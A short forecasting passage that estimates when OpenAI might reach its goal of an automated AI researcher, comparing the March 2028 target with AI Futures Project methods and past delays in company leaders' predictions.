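
OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is later than the dates from most of the AI Futures Project's November methods. In November 2026, that goal was 16 months away. Company leaders' recent predictions have taken between one and three times as long as planned to come true. If the same is true of this goal, OpenAI will reach it between March 2028 and November 2030.
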